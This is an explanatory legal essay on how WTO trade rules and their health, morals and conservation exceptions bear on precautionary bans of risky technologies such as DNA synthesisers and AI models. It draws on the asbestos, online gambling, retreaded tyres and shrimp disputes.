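# Trade Liberalisation Rules and Precautionary Restrictions on Emerging Technologies in Treaty Design

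## What trade agreements require and how they allow exceptions

The 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed by treaty to keep most trade between them open. The WTO agreements forbid most bans and quotas and forbid governments to favour one trading partner over another. New technologies sometimes give governments a reason to do these things. A government may fear a harm so large or irreversible that waiting for proof could mean acting too late (a catastrophic risk). It may therefore limit a product, service or technology before scientists have established that it is dangerous (a precautionary restriction). Whether WTO law allows this depends on which obligation the restriction breaches and how the exceptions are worded. States writing a new treaty on a dangerous technology face the same questions in advance.

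In a hypothetical case, a state fears that someone will use a benchtop DNA synthesiser, a machine that prints genetic material to order, to make a pandemic virus, although nobody has yet done so. The state bans imports of the machines, and it bans exports so that its manufacturers cannot supply a careless or malicious buyer abroad. It exempts trade with five allies that have joined it in a safety treaty, and it stops foreign companies from selling made-to-order DNA to its residents as a service. A trading partner that makes the machines and has not joined the treaty takes the matter to the WTO.

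### The obligations at stake

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries negotiated in 1947, governs trade in goods. The WTO took over the agreement when it opened in 1995. The WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a 1998 handbook that reprints the text, describes a three-part structure common to goods and services: broad principles, additional agreements on particular subjects, and each country's schedule of market-access commitments.

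The exemption for the five allies is the easiest part of the ban to challenge. GATT Article I requires most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment. A member that gives an advantage to a product from or bound for one country must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from or bound for every other member. Because the rule covers both imports and exports, the partner can complain about both halves of the ban. Panels have not always agreed on how strictly to read "unconditionally", but a privilege that depends on which treaties a foreign government has signed is close to a central case of what the article forbids. *Reforming trade rules to drive development* (2026), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that the rule is meant to give small economies terms that they could not have bargained for alone. It also finds the principle under strain, as governments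 turn to trade among trusted partners and to measures that they justify by national security or the environment.

National treatment, in Article III, governs goods once they are inside the country. Imported products must receive treatment no less favourable than like domestic products under all laws that affect their sale, transport, distribution or use. A state that banned imported synthesisers while its own factories went on selling them at home would have little defence, but one that banned everyone from selling or owning the machines would have a much stronger case. Under a note to Article III, national treatment also covers a domestic rule that customs officers enforce at the border, and an even-handed ban of that kind may breach no rule.

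Exports have no equivalent shelter. Article XI forbids quantitative restrictions (bans, quotas and restrictive licences) on imports and on "the exportation or sale for export of any product". The WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*, a chapter in a digest of GATT practice, shows that panels have read it broadly. In one case from the 1980s, Japan's trade ministry repeatedly asked the country's chip makers to stop exporting below cost to markets other than the United States, while it collected their export prices and monitored their costs. Japan argued that these requests were not legally binding and so were not restrictions. In 1988 the panel found that companies had sufficient incentives to comply and that the restriction essentially depended on government action. It concluded that the arrangement differed from a formal export control only in form. A government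 that pressed its synthesiser makers to stop exporting voluntarily would risk the same finding.

A state challenging a trade restriction under Article XI does not have to show that trade fell. A 1990 panel noted that an import quota counts as a restriction whether or not it impedes imports. The rule remains in force. *Export Control of Natural Resources* (Matsushita, 2011) analyses a WTO panel ruling against China's export restrictions on natural resources, in a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Mexico. Article XI does allow temporary export bans to relieve critical shortages of food or other essential products, but this exception does not cover bans imposed for fear of misuse abroad.

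The ban on mail-order DNA falls under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). MFN treatment applies there in all sectors, apart from exemptions each country has listed. Market access and national treatment apply only in the sectors a country has entered in its schedule, and only on the terms it wrote there. The banning state is therefore in breach if it opened the relevant sector without limits and then shut out foreign suppliers, but it has no market-access commitment to break if it left the sector out. Members wrote most of these schedules in the 1990s, so whether a commitment applies to a new service can depend on which old heading covers it.

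Two more agreements apply to regulation that falls short of a ban. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules on product characteristics, such as a requirement that every synthesiser contain software that screens orders for dangerous sequences. Such a rule may not discriminate, and it may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not meeting that objective. The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers measures against pests, diseases, toxins and contaminants, which must be based on a scientific risk assessment. It could well cover a ban on an engineered crop or microbe, but probably not a restriction on a laboratory machine.

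### The order of a challenge and the burden of proof

The partner first requests consultations. If they fail, it requests a panel, normally made up of three trade specialists. Because several agreements can apply to one measure, the panel decides which ones do, and then whether the measure breaches an obligation in any of them. It considers exceptions only if it finds a breach.

The main exceptions are the general exceptions in GATT Article XX, which have a counterpart in GATS Article XIV. Article XX allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", among other aims, according to the text in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*. Its opening paragraph, the chapeau, bars applying these measures in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail" or that disguises a restriction on trade. Panels consider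 the listed aim before the chapeau, according to *Justifiable Reasons*, by Japan's trade ministry, METI. So a state whose measure fails only at the chapeau may keep the measure if it changes how it applies it. For example, a state that bans imports but favours five allies might save its ban by ending the favourable treatment. A separate exception for essential security interests has its own tests.

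The WTO's rule on who must prove what comes from *US – Wool Shirts and Blouses* (1997), in which India challenged a temporary US limit on imports of woven wool shirts and blouses. The two countries disagreed about which of them had to make its case. The Appellate Body adopted the rule used in most legal systems, that whoever asserts a claim or a defence must prove it. Once a party has brought enough evidence to raise a presumption in its favour, the burden shifts, and the other side loses unless it rebuts the presumption. How much evidence is enough varies by provision and by case. In this dispute, India had to present evidence of a breach first. It presented enough, and the United States failed to rebut it.

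The ruling also described Article XX as "in the nature of affirmative defences", so a state that relies on such a defence must prove it. For the synthesiser ban, the burdens of proof fall roughly as follows.

| Point in dispute | Who must prove it |
|---|---|
| The ban breaches MFN treatment, national treatment or Article XI | Complaining state |
| The ban serves an aim listed in Article XX and is necessary for it | Banning state |
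| A less restrictive measure would give the same protection | Complaining state proposes one; banning state must show that it would not do |
| The ban, as applied, satisfies the chapeau | Banning state |
| A technical regulation restricts trade more than necessary (TBT Agreement) | Complaining state |
| A health measure lacks a proper risk assessment (SPS Agreement) | Complaining state |

There are sensible reasons for making the banning state prove its defence. Mavroidis, in a lecture for the United Nations, says the burden guards against governments invoking exceptions opportunistically. The banning state also usually knows more about its own measure and motives than the complaining state. But the party with the burden loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, and precautionary restrictions are by definition adopted on incomplete evidence. The last two rows of the table therefore matter,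 because a government that regulates the design of synthesisers under the TBT Agreement starts with the burden on its opponent, whereas one that bans them and pleads Article XX starts with the burden on itself.

Governments in that position do not often win. Respondents have lost about 91% of the WTO cases that reached a final ruling, according to Public Citizen, a US advocacy group critical of the WTO, and defences based on exceptions have fared even worse. The 91% figure overstates the odds against any particular measure, because governments seldom pursue weak cases, but the record is still a poor basis for a treaty.

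In the same 1997 ruling, the Appellate Body held that a panel may stop once it has settled enough claims to resolve the dispute. A panel that found the synthesiser ban contrary to Article XI and not justified under Article XX could therefore leave the national treatment question open. That would give the next government with a similar concern little guidance on national treatment.

### Exceptions and carve-outs

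An exception is a defence that can excuse a state after a panel has found a breach. A carve-out removes the subject from the obligation, so no breach arises and neither the necessity test nor the chapeau applies. GATT has clauses of both types. Under one carve-out, the national treatment article "shall not apply" to rules on goods that government agencies buy for governmental purposes and not for resale. A government that buys only domestic synthesisers for its public laboratories therefore needs no health or security reason under that article.

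Whether a trade agreement makes an exception for certain measures or excludes them from its scope changes what the parties argue about. Suppose a future agreement covers DNA synthesisers. If it has an exception for measures necessary to protect life from engineered pathogens, a state that bans synthesisers has to prove that the ban is necessary, which involves scientific uncertainty. If the agreement instead excludes measures on DNA synthesis equipment, the parties argue about what counts as such equipment, which lawyers can decide without resolving the scientific questions.

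The wording of a clause does not always show whether it is a carve-out or an exception. Article XI's prohibition "shall not extend to" certain restrictions on farm imports, which reads like a carve-out. In 1997, however, the WTO Appellate Body grouped one of those clauses with Article XX as a limited exception that the party relying on it must prove. Negotiators who want a true carve-out would be wise to state in the treaty who bears the burden of proof.

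Carve-outs also protect bad measures. A state could use a clause on DNA synthesis equipment to shut out a foreign competitor for commercial reasons, and the competitor's government could not invoke a chapeau, the introductory clause that bars disguised restrictions on trade. Countries with exports to defend will therefore press for narrow definitions, which tend to become outdated quickly when the technology is new. States can also use waivers or clauses that rank one treaty above another, and both have precedents.

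### Weak and strong precaution

In its weak form, precaution allows a government to restrict a technology even when the scientific evidence of danger is incomplete. In its strong form, it requires the proponent of a technology to prove that it is safe before anyone may use or sell it. Most countries already apply something like the strong form to new medicines, since a company must satisfy a regulator with trial results before it can market a drug.

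WTO law partly accommodates the weak form of the precautionary principle. Article XX of the GATT does not demand certainty, and the SPS Agreement permits provisional measures, on conditions, when scientific evidence is insufficient. The strong form is harder to reconcile with WTO law. A government may require every manufacturer, foreign or domestic, to prove safety before sale, but if that requirement breaches a GATT obligation, the government must prove that it needs the requirement. A lack of evidence then counts against the government in a WTO dispute, even though it counts against the manufacturer in national licensing.

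*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states, rather than just permitting them, to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. It bases this duty on the human right to life and the weak form of the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of full scientific certainty where harm may be irreversible. The paper argues that this is a general principle of international law, but accepts that its exact legal scope and content are disputed and that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is. Even if the duty exists, it leaves states to choose how to meet it, so a trading partner could argue that licensing or compulsory screening would do so just as well as an import ban.

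Risk assessments and necessity tests both work best with a record of past harm, so they are hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened. For a familiar hazard, officials can count the injured and compare places that restrict the product with places that do not. Officials would also struggle to show that a restriction on a catastrophic risk had worked. If no engineered pandemic occurs under the synthesiser ban, they cannot easily tell whether the ban prevented one or the fear was groundless.

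One way round this is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, which would outweigh a great deal of lost trade. But this result depends entirely on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, and there may be no data to derive it from, only expert opinion. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A panel would have to decide how far such a survey is evidence of the risk itself, and the agreements provide little guidance on this.

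If a large enough feared harm could make up for any lack of evidence, a government could shelter an industry simply by describing a frightening scenario. Checking whether a state applies its restrictions consistently is a partial safeguard that does not depend on the science. A state that bans DNA synthesisers from one country but admits identical machines with identical safeguards from five others needs to explain the difference, however likely or unlikely a pandemic is.

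### Enforcement in late 2026

A panel ruling takes legal effect only when the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, adopts the panel's report. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains that the body does not adopt a report while an appeal is pending. Three members of the Appellate Body normally hear an appeal. The United States blocked the appointment of successors, and in December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended. The remaining member left a year later. A state that loses before a panel can therefore prevent adoption by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The winner then cannot obtain the WTO's authorisation to retaliate.

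The blockage shows no sign of ending. In September 2026 the United States for the 100th time prevented members from starting to fill the vacancies, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. By 24 November it had done so 102 times. Colombia put forward the proposal to start filling them that day on behalf of 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States replied that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and that it had already identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

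Panels still hear disputes. One circulated a report in July 2026 on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles, and the two governments have repeatedly postponed its adoption while they look for a settlement. At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new US duties, and the United States objected, which a respondent can do only once. Governments use the system less than they did. UNCTAD counted an average of 19 new disputes a year from 2010 to 2019 and 8.5 a year from 2020 to 2025, although the number rose from 5 in 2020 to 13 in 2025. Losing members do not always comply with final rulings. The agenda for the October 2026 meeting listed reports on eight rulings that had still not been carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

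In 2020, some WTO members set up a substitute appeal system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the MPIA to 62 members that account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The participants named in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) include China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, South Korea or Taiwan, which are all central to the supply of advanced chips.

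The outcome of a dispute over the synthesiser ban therefore depends largely on whether both states belong to the MPIA. If they do, the banning state can expect a binding result and needs a defence that will survive an appeal. If either does not, the banning state can lose before a panel, file an appeal that no one can hear and keep its ban, though its partner may retaliate without WTO authorisation. Members have begun to discuss making panel reports final, which would prevent such appeals. The October 2026 meeting of the General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, ended without any decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

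## Health and morals exceptions in practice: asbestos, online gambling, tyres and shrimp

A state that has breached a WTO obligation, and cannot block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, has to rely on the exceptions. A panel first decides whether the measure pursues a listed aim and has the required link to it, before turning to the chapeau. A measure to protect health or public morals must be "necessary". GATT, but not GATS, also has an exception for measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, a link that is easier to prove.

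The WTO Appellate Body set out the necessity test in its 2005 ruling on online gambling. A panel weighs the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect it and how far the measure restricts trade. It then compares the measure with any less restrictive alternative proposed by the complaining state. The alternative must give the level of protection that the regulating state has chosen. It does not count if it exists only in theory, or if the regulating state could adopt it only at prohibitive cost or with substantial technical difficulty. In an earlier case on beef sales in South Korea, the Appellate Body had described a scale from "making a contribution to" an aim to being "indispensable" for it, and had placed "necessary" significantly closer to "indispensable".

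The chapeau concerns a different kind of discrimination from the one that put the state in breach. Otherwise the exception could never justify a measure that broke the MFN rule. A state may treat countries differently if it has a good enough reason, and much of the case law is about which reasons qualify.

### Asbestos and the choice of zero risk

France banned the manufacture, import and sale of all varieties of asbestos, and of products containing them, from 1 January 1997. The decree made temporary exceptions for some uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, where no safer substitute existed, and required the authorities to review these exceptions every year. Canada, which exported chrysotile, complained that the decree broke the national treatment rule because products made with polyvinyl alcohol, cellulose or glass fibres stayed on the French market. The complaint depended on whether those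 fibres and chrysotile were "like" products.

The panel ruled in 2000 that chrysotile asbestos and its substitute fibres were like products. It refused to consider the health risk when comparing them, found a breach, and then excused the breach under Article XX(b), the health exception. In the WTO's *European Communities* (2001), the Appellate Body reversed the ruling on likeness. It compared the fibres by their physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and tariff classification. It counted chrysotile's tendency to cause cancer, which international bodies had recognised since 1977, among its physical properties. Products that differ so much can still be like if they compete closely enough, but the complaining state has a heavy burden to prove it. Canada had insisted that consumers' tastes were irrelevant and had offered no evidence about them, so it had not proved a breach.

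One of the three members hearing the appeal would have gone further and declared the fibres unlike. That member found it hard to imagine market evidence that could outweigh the undisputed deadliness of one of the fibres. Horn and Weiler (2004) considered the result uncontroversial but the reasoning inconclusive, and could not say whether the ruling was a paradigm shift or just a badly reasoned case.

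A state that bans a dangerous product has good reason to argue that it is unlike the permitted alternatives, since there is then no breach to excuse. This argument suits precautionary restrictions less well, because the physical difference that decided the asbestos case was proven. Evidence about consumers might even help the exporter show that the products are alike where the feared harm is catastrophic. Builders may avoid asbestos cement because they would breathe the dust themselves, but a laboratory choosing between a DNA synthesiser with screening software and one without it bears almost none of the risk of a pandemic, and may buy the cheaper machine.

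The Appellate Body also upheld the health defence, and this part of the ruling is more useful for new technologies. Canada argued that the panel should have quantified the risk itself, but the Appellate Body answered that a state may evaluate a risk qualitatively. The panel had identified the diseases, established how serious they were, and noted that scientists had found no safe minimum level of exposure for the cancers.

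Canada proposed "controlled use" instead of a ban, meaning rules on how people handle asbestos products. WTO members may choose their own level of health protection, and France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, so it could not reasonably be expected to adopt a measure that let the same risk continue. The panel had found that controlled use was not proven to work in general and was especially doubtful for building workers and people doing their own repairs. Even where employers applied the practices more reliably, a significant risk of disease could remain. France did not have to show that the substitute fibres were harmless, because the evidence indicated that they were less dangerous than asbestos.

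A state may therefore aim for zero risk from a particular source and reject any alternative that leaves some risk. If the state in the synthesiser case had decided that no dangerous sequence should ever be printed, software that missed one order in ten thousand would not be an adequate substitute for a ban. But the state's conduct would have to match its stated goal. A government that banned foreign machines but tolerated identical ones in its own laboratories would struggle to persuade a panel that its goal was zero risk.

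Canada also objected that the panel had not decided where the weight of the scientific evidence lay. The Appellate Body replied that the panel did not have to, because a government may rely in good faith on "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" and need not follow the majority of scientists. The Appellate Body took this principle from an earlier dispute under the SPS Agreement, which later governed the challenge to Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops.

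Governments worried about catastrophic risk have good reason to cite this passage, but France hardly needed it. All four experts the panel consulted agreed that chrysotile cement was a health risk, and the cancers in question kill almost everyone who develops them. The disagreement was about how dangerous the cement products were in use and whether careful handling would make them safe enough. The ruling does not settle how a panel would treat a respected minority that warned of a harm nobody had yet observed.

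### Online gambling and the zero quota

Antigua and Barbuda developed an internet gambling industry to make up for declining tourism income, according to Antigua News' *Antigua and Barbuda Urges Swift Resolution as 20-Year WTO Dispute with US* (2023). The United States prosecuted foreign operators under federal laws against remote gambling, and Antigua took the matter to the WTO in March 2003.

The United States had listed recreational services in its GATS schedule, and the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this entry committed the country to opening its market to gambling. The United States maintained that it had never meant to make such a commitment, but Antigua called this argument "disingenuous", according to IP-Watch's *Antigua to Retaliate Against US by Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013). Wohl, a US government trade analyst, cites the dispute as an example of how market-access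 commitments can have unexpected and undesirable consequences. The United States could have prevented the case by adding a few words to its schedule to exclude gambling.

GATS Article XVI forbids a country with a full commitment to limit the number of service suppliers "in the form of numerical quotas". The United States pointed out that its laws contained no numbers and argued that prohibiting an activity was not a quota. The panel thought this reading absurd, because the rule would then forbid a limit of ten suppliers but allow a law prohibiting all foreign services. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that the text was ambiguous but reasoned that zero is a quantity. It cited guidelines that negotiators had used in 1993 to write their schedules, which described a nationality requirement for suppliers as equivalent to a zero quota. It concluded that banning a service breaches a full commitment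 to admit it. Banning a single means of delivery, such as the internet, also breaches the commitment.

Under GATS, a country that has opened a service sector without limits needs an exception to ban a service in that sector. GATS is therefore stricter than GATT, under which a ban that treats domestic and foreign products alike may breach no rule. The US gambling laws did not distinguish on their face between American and foreign suppliers, but they still breached the GATS market-access rule.

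The United States relied on the exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. The panel defined public morals as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct", and accepted that the laws addressed money laundering, organised crime, fraud, and gambling by children and addicts. It still found the laws unnecessary, because the United States had turned down Antigua's invitation to negotiate and so had not explored the alternatives.

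The Appellate Body reversed this finding because consultations are a process with an uncertain outcome, so a panel cannot compare them with a ban for how well they protect people. The United States had to present a case that its laws were necessary, and Antigua then had to propose something better. The Appellate Body said that requiring the United States to identify and disprove every conceivable alternative would be impracticable and often impossible. Apart from consultations, Antigua proposed nothing that the panel considered a real alternative. The panel had also accepted that remote gambling carried particular dangers because of its speed, volume and international reach, the near-anonymity of its customers and the ease of entry for new operators. The Appellate Body held that the ban was necessary.

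The defence failed at the chapeau because another federal law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or online across state lines. The United States replied that the Act was a civil statute and could not repeal criminal laws by implication. This did not persuade the panel, and the Appellate Body let the panel's assessment stand. The Appellate Body rejected the defence solely because the United States had not proved that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied to domestic as well as foreign companies. It did not find that the Act actually permitted domestic companies to do what foreign ones could not.

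Two other aspects of the chapeau ruling favour governments. Antigua had complained that prosecutors were pursuing one of its operators while leaving American companies alone, but it cited only five cases. The Appellate Body held that isolated cases prove little without evidence of the overall number of suppliers, the pattern of enforcement and the reasons for not prosecuting. It also let the panel judge online gambling separately from casinos, because remote supply had its own risks. The United States argued only that its laws did not discriminate. It might have done better if it had also argued, in the alternative, that any discrimination was justified.

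The United States did not change its laws, and in March 2007 a second panel found that it had failed to comply, according to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Antigua asked to impose $3.44 billion a year in trade retaliation (Taipei Times, 2007), while the United States put Antigua's loss at $500,000. The arbitrators disagreed about how to calculate the loss, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, and in December 2007 they set the figure at $21 million a year.

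Antigua could hardly hurt the United States by restricting American services without hurting itself more. The award, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007), therefore allowed it to suspend its intellectual property obligations. These cover copyright, trademarks, industrial designs and patents, according to Third World Network. Antigua announced in January 2013 that it would suspend them, but the dispute was still unsettled at the end of 2023.

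The United States also began withdrawing its gambling commitment under GATS Article XXI, which lets a member withdraw a commitment if it compensates the members affected. In late 2007 USTR announced an agreement with some of them that offered access to the US market for warehousing, technical testing, research and development, and outbound international letters. A country that finds that an old commitment covers a dangerous service can do the same if it has something to offer and time to negotiate.

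### Banning an AI model supplied over the internet

A company that lets foreign customers use its AI model over the internet supplies a service across a border, much as Antigua's betting sites did. A government might ban such a model because it fears that the model could help users make a biological weapon. If the government has fully committed the model's sector, the ban is a zero quota, even if it applies equally to domestic companies. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a chapter on GATS and data-driven technologies, likewise concludes that a ban on commercial facial recognition software could conflict with market access and non-discrimination obligations.

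The government could invoke the exception for protecting life, which GATS also lists, or the one for public morals. The chapter describes how panels have read public morals broadly, to include animal welfare, censorship and reducing the digital divide. The public morals exception is harder to apply to the EU AI Act.

The gambling ruling should help the government argue that its restriction is necessary, because an online model resembles online betting in its reach, its speed and how little its supplier may know about its users. The complaining state would propose alternatives such as safety testing, filters on dangerous answers or identity checks on customers. Under the reasoning in the asbestos case, these alternatives would be inadequate if the government had chosen to eliminate the risk and they left a significant part of it in place. According to the chapter, panels are likely to treat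 industry certification as a complement to regulation rather than a replacement for it.

The government would still have to show that its ban contributed to safety. That would be difficult if residents could download the same model and run it on their own computers, or if an equally capable model remained on sale. If the model still on sale came from a domestic company, the government would also have to prove, under the chapeau, that the domestic model was safer in some relevant way. The United States lost merely because it was unclear whether a domestic exemption existed, so a careful government would write into its law that the ban covers domestic suppliers. It would also open any exemption, such as one for research or defence, to foreign suppliers on the same terms, or explain in advance why it could not.

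A government could also forbid residents to use the model instead of forbidding the company to supply it. The gambling panel found that the market-access provisions did not cover laws aimed at gamblers rather than suppliers, and the Appellate Body declined to rule on the point. A government could rely on this finding, but the distinction looks fragile because a ban on buying a service keeps foreign suppliers out as effectively as a ban on selling it. National treatment would also still apply.

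If the government lost and kept its ban, the WTO would authorise the exporting country to withdraw trade benefits equal in value to the trade it had lost. This is not a fine, as USTR pointed out after the Antigua award. The amount was $21 million a year for Antigua's small betting industry, and it could be far more for a leading AI model with millions of paying customers in the banning country.

### Tyres and the exemption for Mercosur

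Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres fitted with a new tread. It argued that the ban prevented unnecessary tyre waste, which it linked to dengue, cancer and environmental contamination. The European Communities, as the EU was known at the WTO, challenged the ban.

The ban passed the necessity test, under a standard that seemed more generous than the one in the beef case. The Appellate Body held in 2007 that a measure can be necessary without being indispensable. Its contribution to its objective must be "material, not merely marginal or insignificant", particularly when the measure restricts trade as severely as an import ban. Rangel (2022) notes in *WTO General Exceptions*, a report for Public Citizen, that most scholars saw this as a significant concession to governments.

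Brazil lost because it did not apply the ban to every country. Uruguay, its partner in the South American trade bloc Mercosur, had requested arbitration over the restrictions, according to the Center for Inter-legality Research's *Brazil — Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*. The Mercosur tribunal ruled that they broke the bloc's prohibition on new trade restrictions. Brazil complied by exempting its Mercosur partners, and the European Communities then complained that Brazil was discriminating against European tyres.

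The WTO panel reasoned that the exemption would become unjustifiable discrimination only if enough tyres came in under it to significantly undermine the purpose of the ban. The Appellate Body rejected this approach, as USTR's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* records, and looked instead at the reason for the exemption, which was to comply with a Mercosur ruling. That ruling had nothing to do with protecting health, and complying with it worked against that aim, "to however small a degree", because a tyre from Uruguay becomes the same waste as a tyre from Europe. The exemption therefore amounted to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination.

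Lavranos (2009), in *The Brazilian Tyres Case*, criticised the decision for putting trade above health and for showing remarkably little deference to the Mercosur tribunal. Brazil was in a difficult position, since one tribunal had ruled against it for including its neighbours in the ban and another then ruled against it for leaving them out. But the Appellate Body's approach has advantages for a safety measure. Under the panel's test, the lawfulness of the ban would have changed with the volume of trade, and Brazil could have kept a gap in its health protection for reasons unrelated to health. Brazil might also have avoided the conflict by invoking Mercosur law's own health exception before the Mercosur tribunal, which the Appellate Body noted it had chosen not to do.

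The ruling poses a problem for any group of states that plans to restrict trade in a technology but exempt its own members. If the state in the synthesiser case can justify exempting its five allies only by saying that its safety treaty requires it, it is in much the same position as Brazil. It has a better justification if the treaty obliges members to license every machine and screen every order, because synthesisers sent to those countries are then less likely to reach people who would misuse them. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties, which restrict trade with non-parties, raise the same issue. Even with a good justification, the state must explain how it would treat a country that takes equivalent precautions but has not joined the treaty, which was part of the issue in the shrimp dispute.

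### Shrimp and the duty to negotiate

Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles. The United States required its own fishing fleet to fit nets with turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, and banned imports of shrimp caught without them. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. The dispute concerned how shrimp were caught abroad, since the shrimp themselves are the same with or without the device. A rule admitting AI systems only from developers who follow certain safety practices would similarly regulate conduct abroad by controlling access to a market.

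The United States conceded that its ban on shrimp imports was a quantitative restriction under Article XI and relied on the exception for exhaustible natural resources. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban related to the conservation of turtles, according to Rangel. It did not rule out conditions on foreign production methods. The ban failed at the chapeau because the United States had not negotiated with all the countries the ban might affect, and because it required exporting countries to adopt a programme essentially the same as its own.

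The United States kept the policy but changed how it applied it. Malaysia challenged the revised version, arguing that the United States had to conclude an international agreement before it could restrict imports. The Appellate Body disagreed in 2001, reasoning that such a requirement would let any negotiating country block the restrictions by refusing to sign. It found that serious, good-faith negotiations were enough, and that the United States had held them with the countries of the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. This was the first time the Appellate Body accepted a general exception as justification for a measure that breached GATT.

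This is consistent with the gambling ruling, in which the United States had no duty to consult Antigua, because the two rulings concern different steps of the test. A measure can be necessary even if the state never discussed it with anyone. But a state that negotiates with some affected countries and ignores others treats them unequally, and it has to justify that under the chapeau.

The 2001 ruling strikes a workable balance for catastrophic risks. A state that fears an engineered pandemic need not wait for a treaty that may never come, and one reluctant exporter cannot veto its precautions. But the state should be able to produce a record of offers to every country that exports the technology, and it should accept different safeguards that work as well as its own. Serious negotiations could take years, however, and neither ruling settles whether a state facing an urgent danger may restrict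 trade first and negotiate afterwards.

### How often the exceptions succeed

Rangel counted 48 occasions up to 2021 on which panels or the Appellate Body analysed a defence under the general exceptions of GATT or GATS, and the defence succeeded on two of them.

| Stage of the analysis | Attempts that reached it | Attempts that failed there |
|---|---|---|
| The panel agrees to consider the exception | 48 | 8 |
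| The measure pursues a listed aim | 40 | 9 |
| The measure is "necessary" or "relates to" the aim | 31 | 17 |
| The measure satisfies the chapeau | 14 | 12 |

Rangel's 48 attempts cover fewer than 48 policies, because he sometimes counts a dispute once for each exception the government pleaded. He also leaves the asbestos case out of the successes because France won on likeness and did not need its health defence, although the Appellate Body upheld that defence too. Including the case would raise the number of successes from two to three, one of them for a health measure.

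Most of the eight attempts that panels declined to consider involved the SPS or TBT Agreements. In one, Indonesia challenged a US ban on sweet-flavoured cigarettes. The panel found a breach of the TBT Agreement and so did not consider the GATT claim or the US health defence. Article XX may therefore not help a government that loses under the TBT Agreement.

Many of these governments arguably lost on discriminatory details and could have kept their policies by correcting them. The two successes in the count support this. Both were American measures to protect animals, one concerning shrimp and turtles, the other labels for tuna caught without harming dolphins. The United States lost both cases at first, then revised the measures and won. It could likewise have fixed its gambling laws by making clear that they applied to bets on horse races, and Brazil's ban would have been much easier to defend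 without the Mercosur exemption.

The reply applies to only some of the failed defences. Twelve attempts failed at the chapeau, but 26 failed earlier, on the measure's aim or its link to that aim, where a repair may mean giving up the measure itself. Some of those 26 were poor candidates for protection anyway. South Korea made most shops choose between selling Korean and foreign beef, which it defended as a way to prevent deceptive labelling. India required solar power developers to use Indian-made cells and modules, which it defended partly by citing its climate commitments. A government with a real safety concern should do better than these. Defences based on health or natural resources made up over 40% of the total and failed only once for lack of a listed aim. No defence based on public morals under GATT failed on that ground.

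Necessity is the greater obstacle. Rangel puts the failure rate at 61% for measures that had to be "necessary" and 37.5% for those that only had to "relate to" their aim. He also finds that governments passed the necessity test in 40% of attempts before the supposedly generous tyres ruling and 35% after it, though the earlier period had only five attempts, so this is weak evidence of a trend. More importantly, he attributes every later failure to doubts by the panel or Appellate Body about how much the measure contributed to its aim. A government would find that contribution especially hard to show for a measure meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

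Rangel answers the argument about repair by saying that a law often cannot pass at all without the discriminatory details. Legislators exempt horse racing because they need votes, and governments exempt neighbours because another treaty obliges them to. He reports that some scholars propose upholding a measure whenever its predominant motive is legitimate. This would have helped Brazil, but it would also help a government that combined a sincere safety concern with a favour to a domestic company. Repair can also be slow. Mexico brought its WTO complaint about tuna labels in 2009, and the United States did not win until 2018.

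Negotiators of a new agreement could adopt several of Rangel's other drafting proposals. They could let each state judge what is necessary, or replace "necessary" with "designed and applied to" achieve the aim. They could make the complaining state prove a breach of the chapeau, on the ground that nobody should have to prove the absence of discrimination. They could also name the treaties whose implementation counts as a legitimate aim. Naming them matters because Article XX(d) excuses measures needed to secure compliance with "laws or regulations", which may not cover treaties. In India's solar case, the Appellate Body held that the international climate instruments India cited did not qualify because they were not part of India's domestic legal system. A state that restricts a technology because a safety treaty requires it to should therefore first enact the treaty in its own law.

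Rangel expects such wording to be easier to obtain in new trade agreements than in the WTO agreements. The wording would protect a state only against claims brought under the agreement that contains it. A trading partner that had not joined could still complain to the WTO, where the original exceptions would apply.

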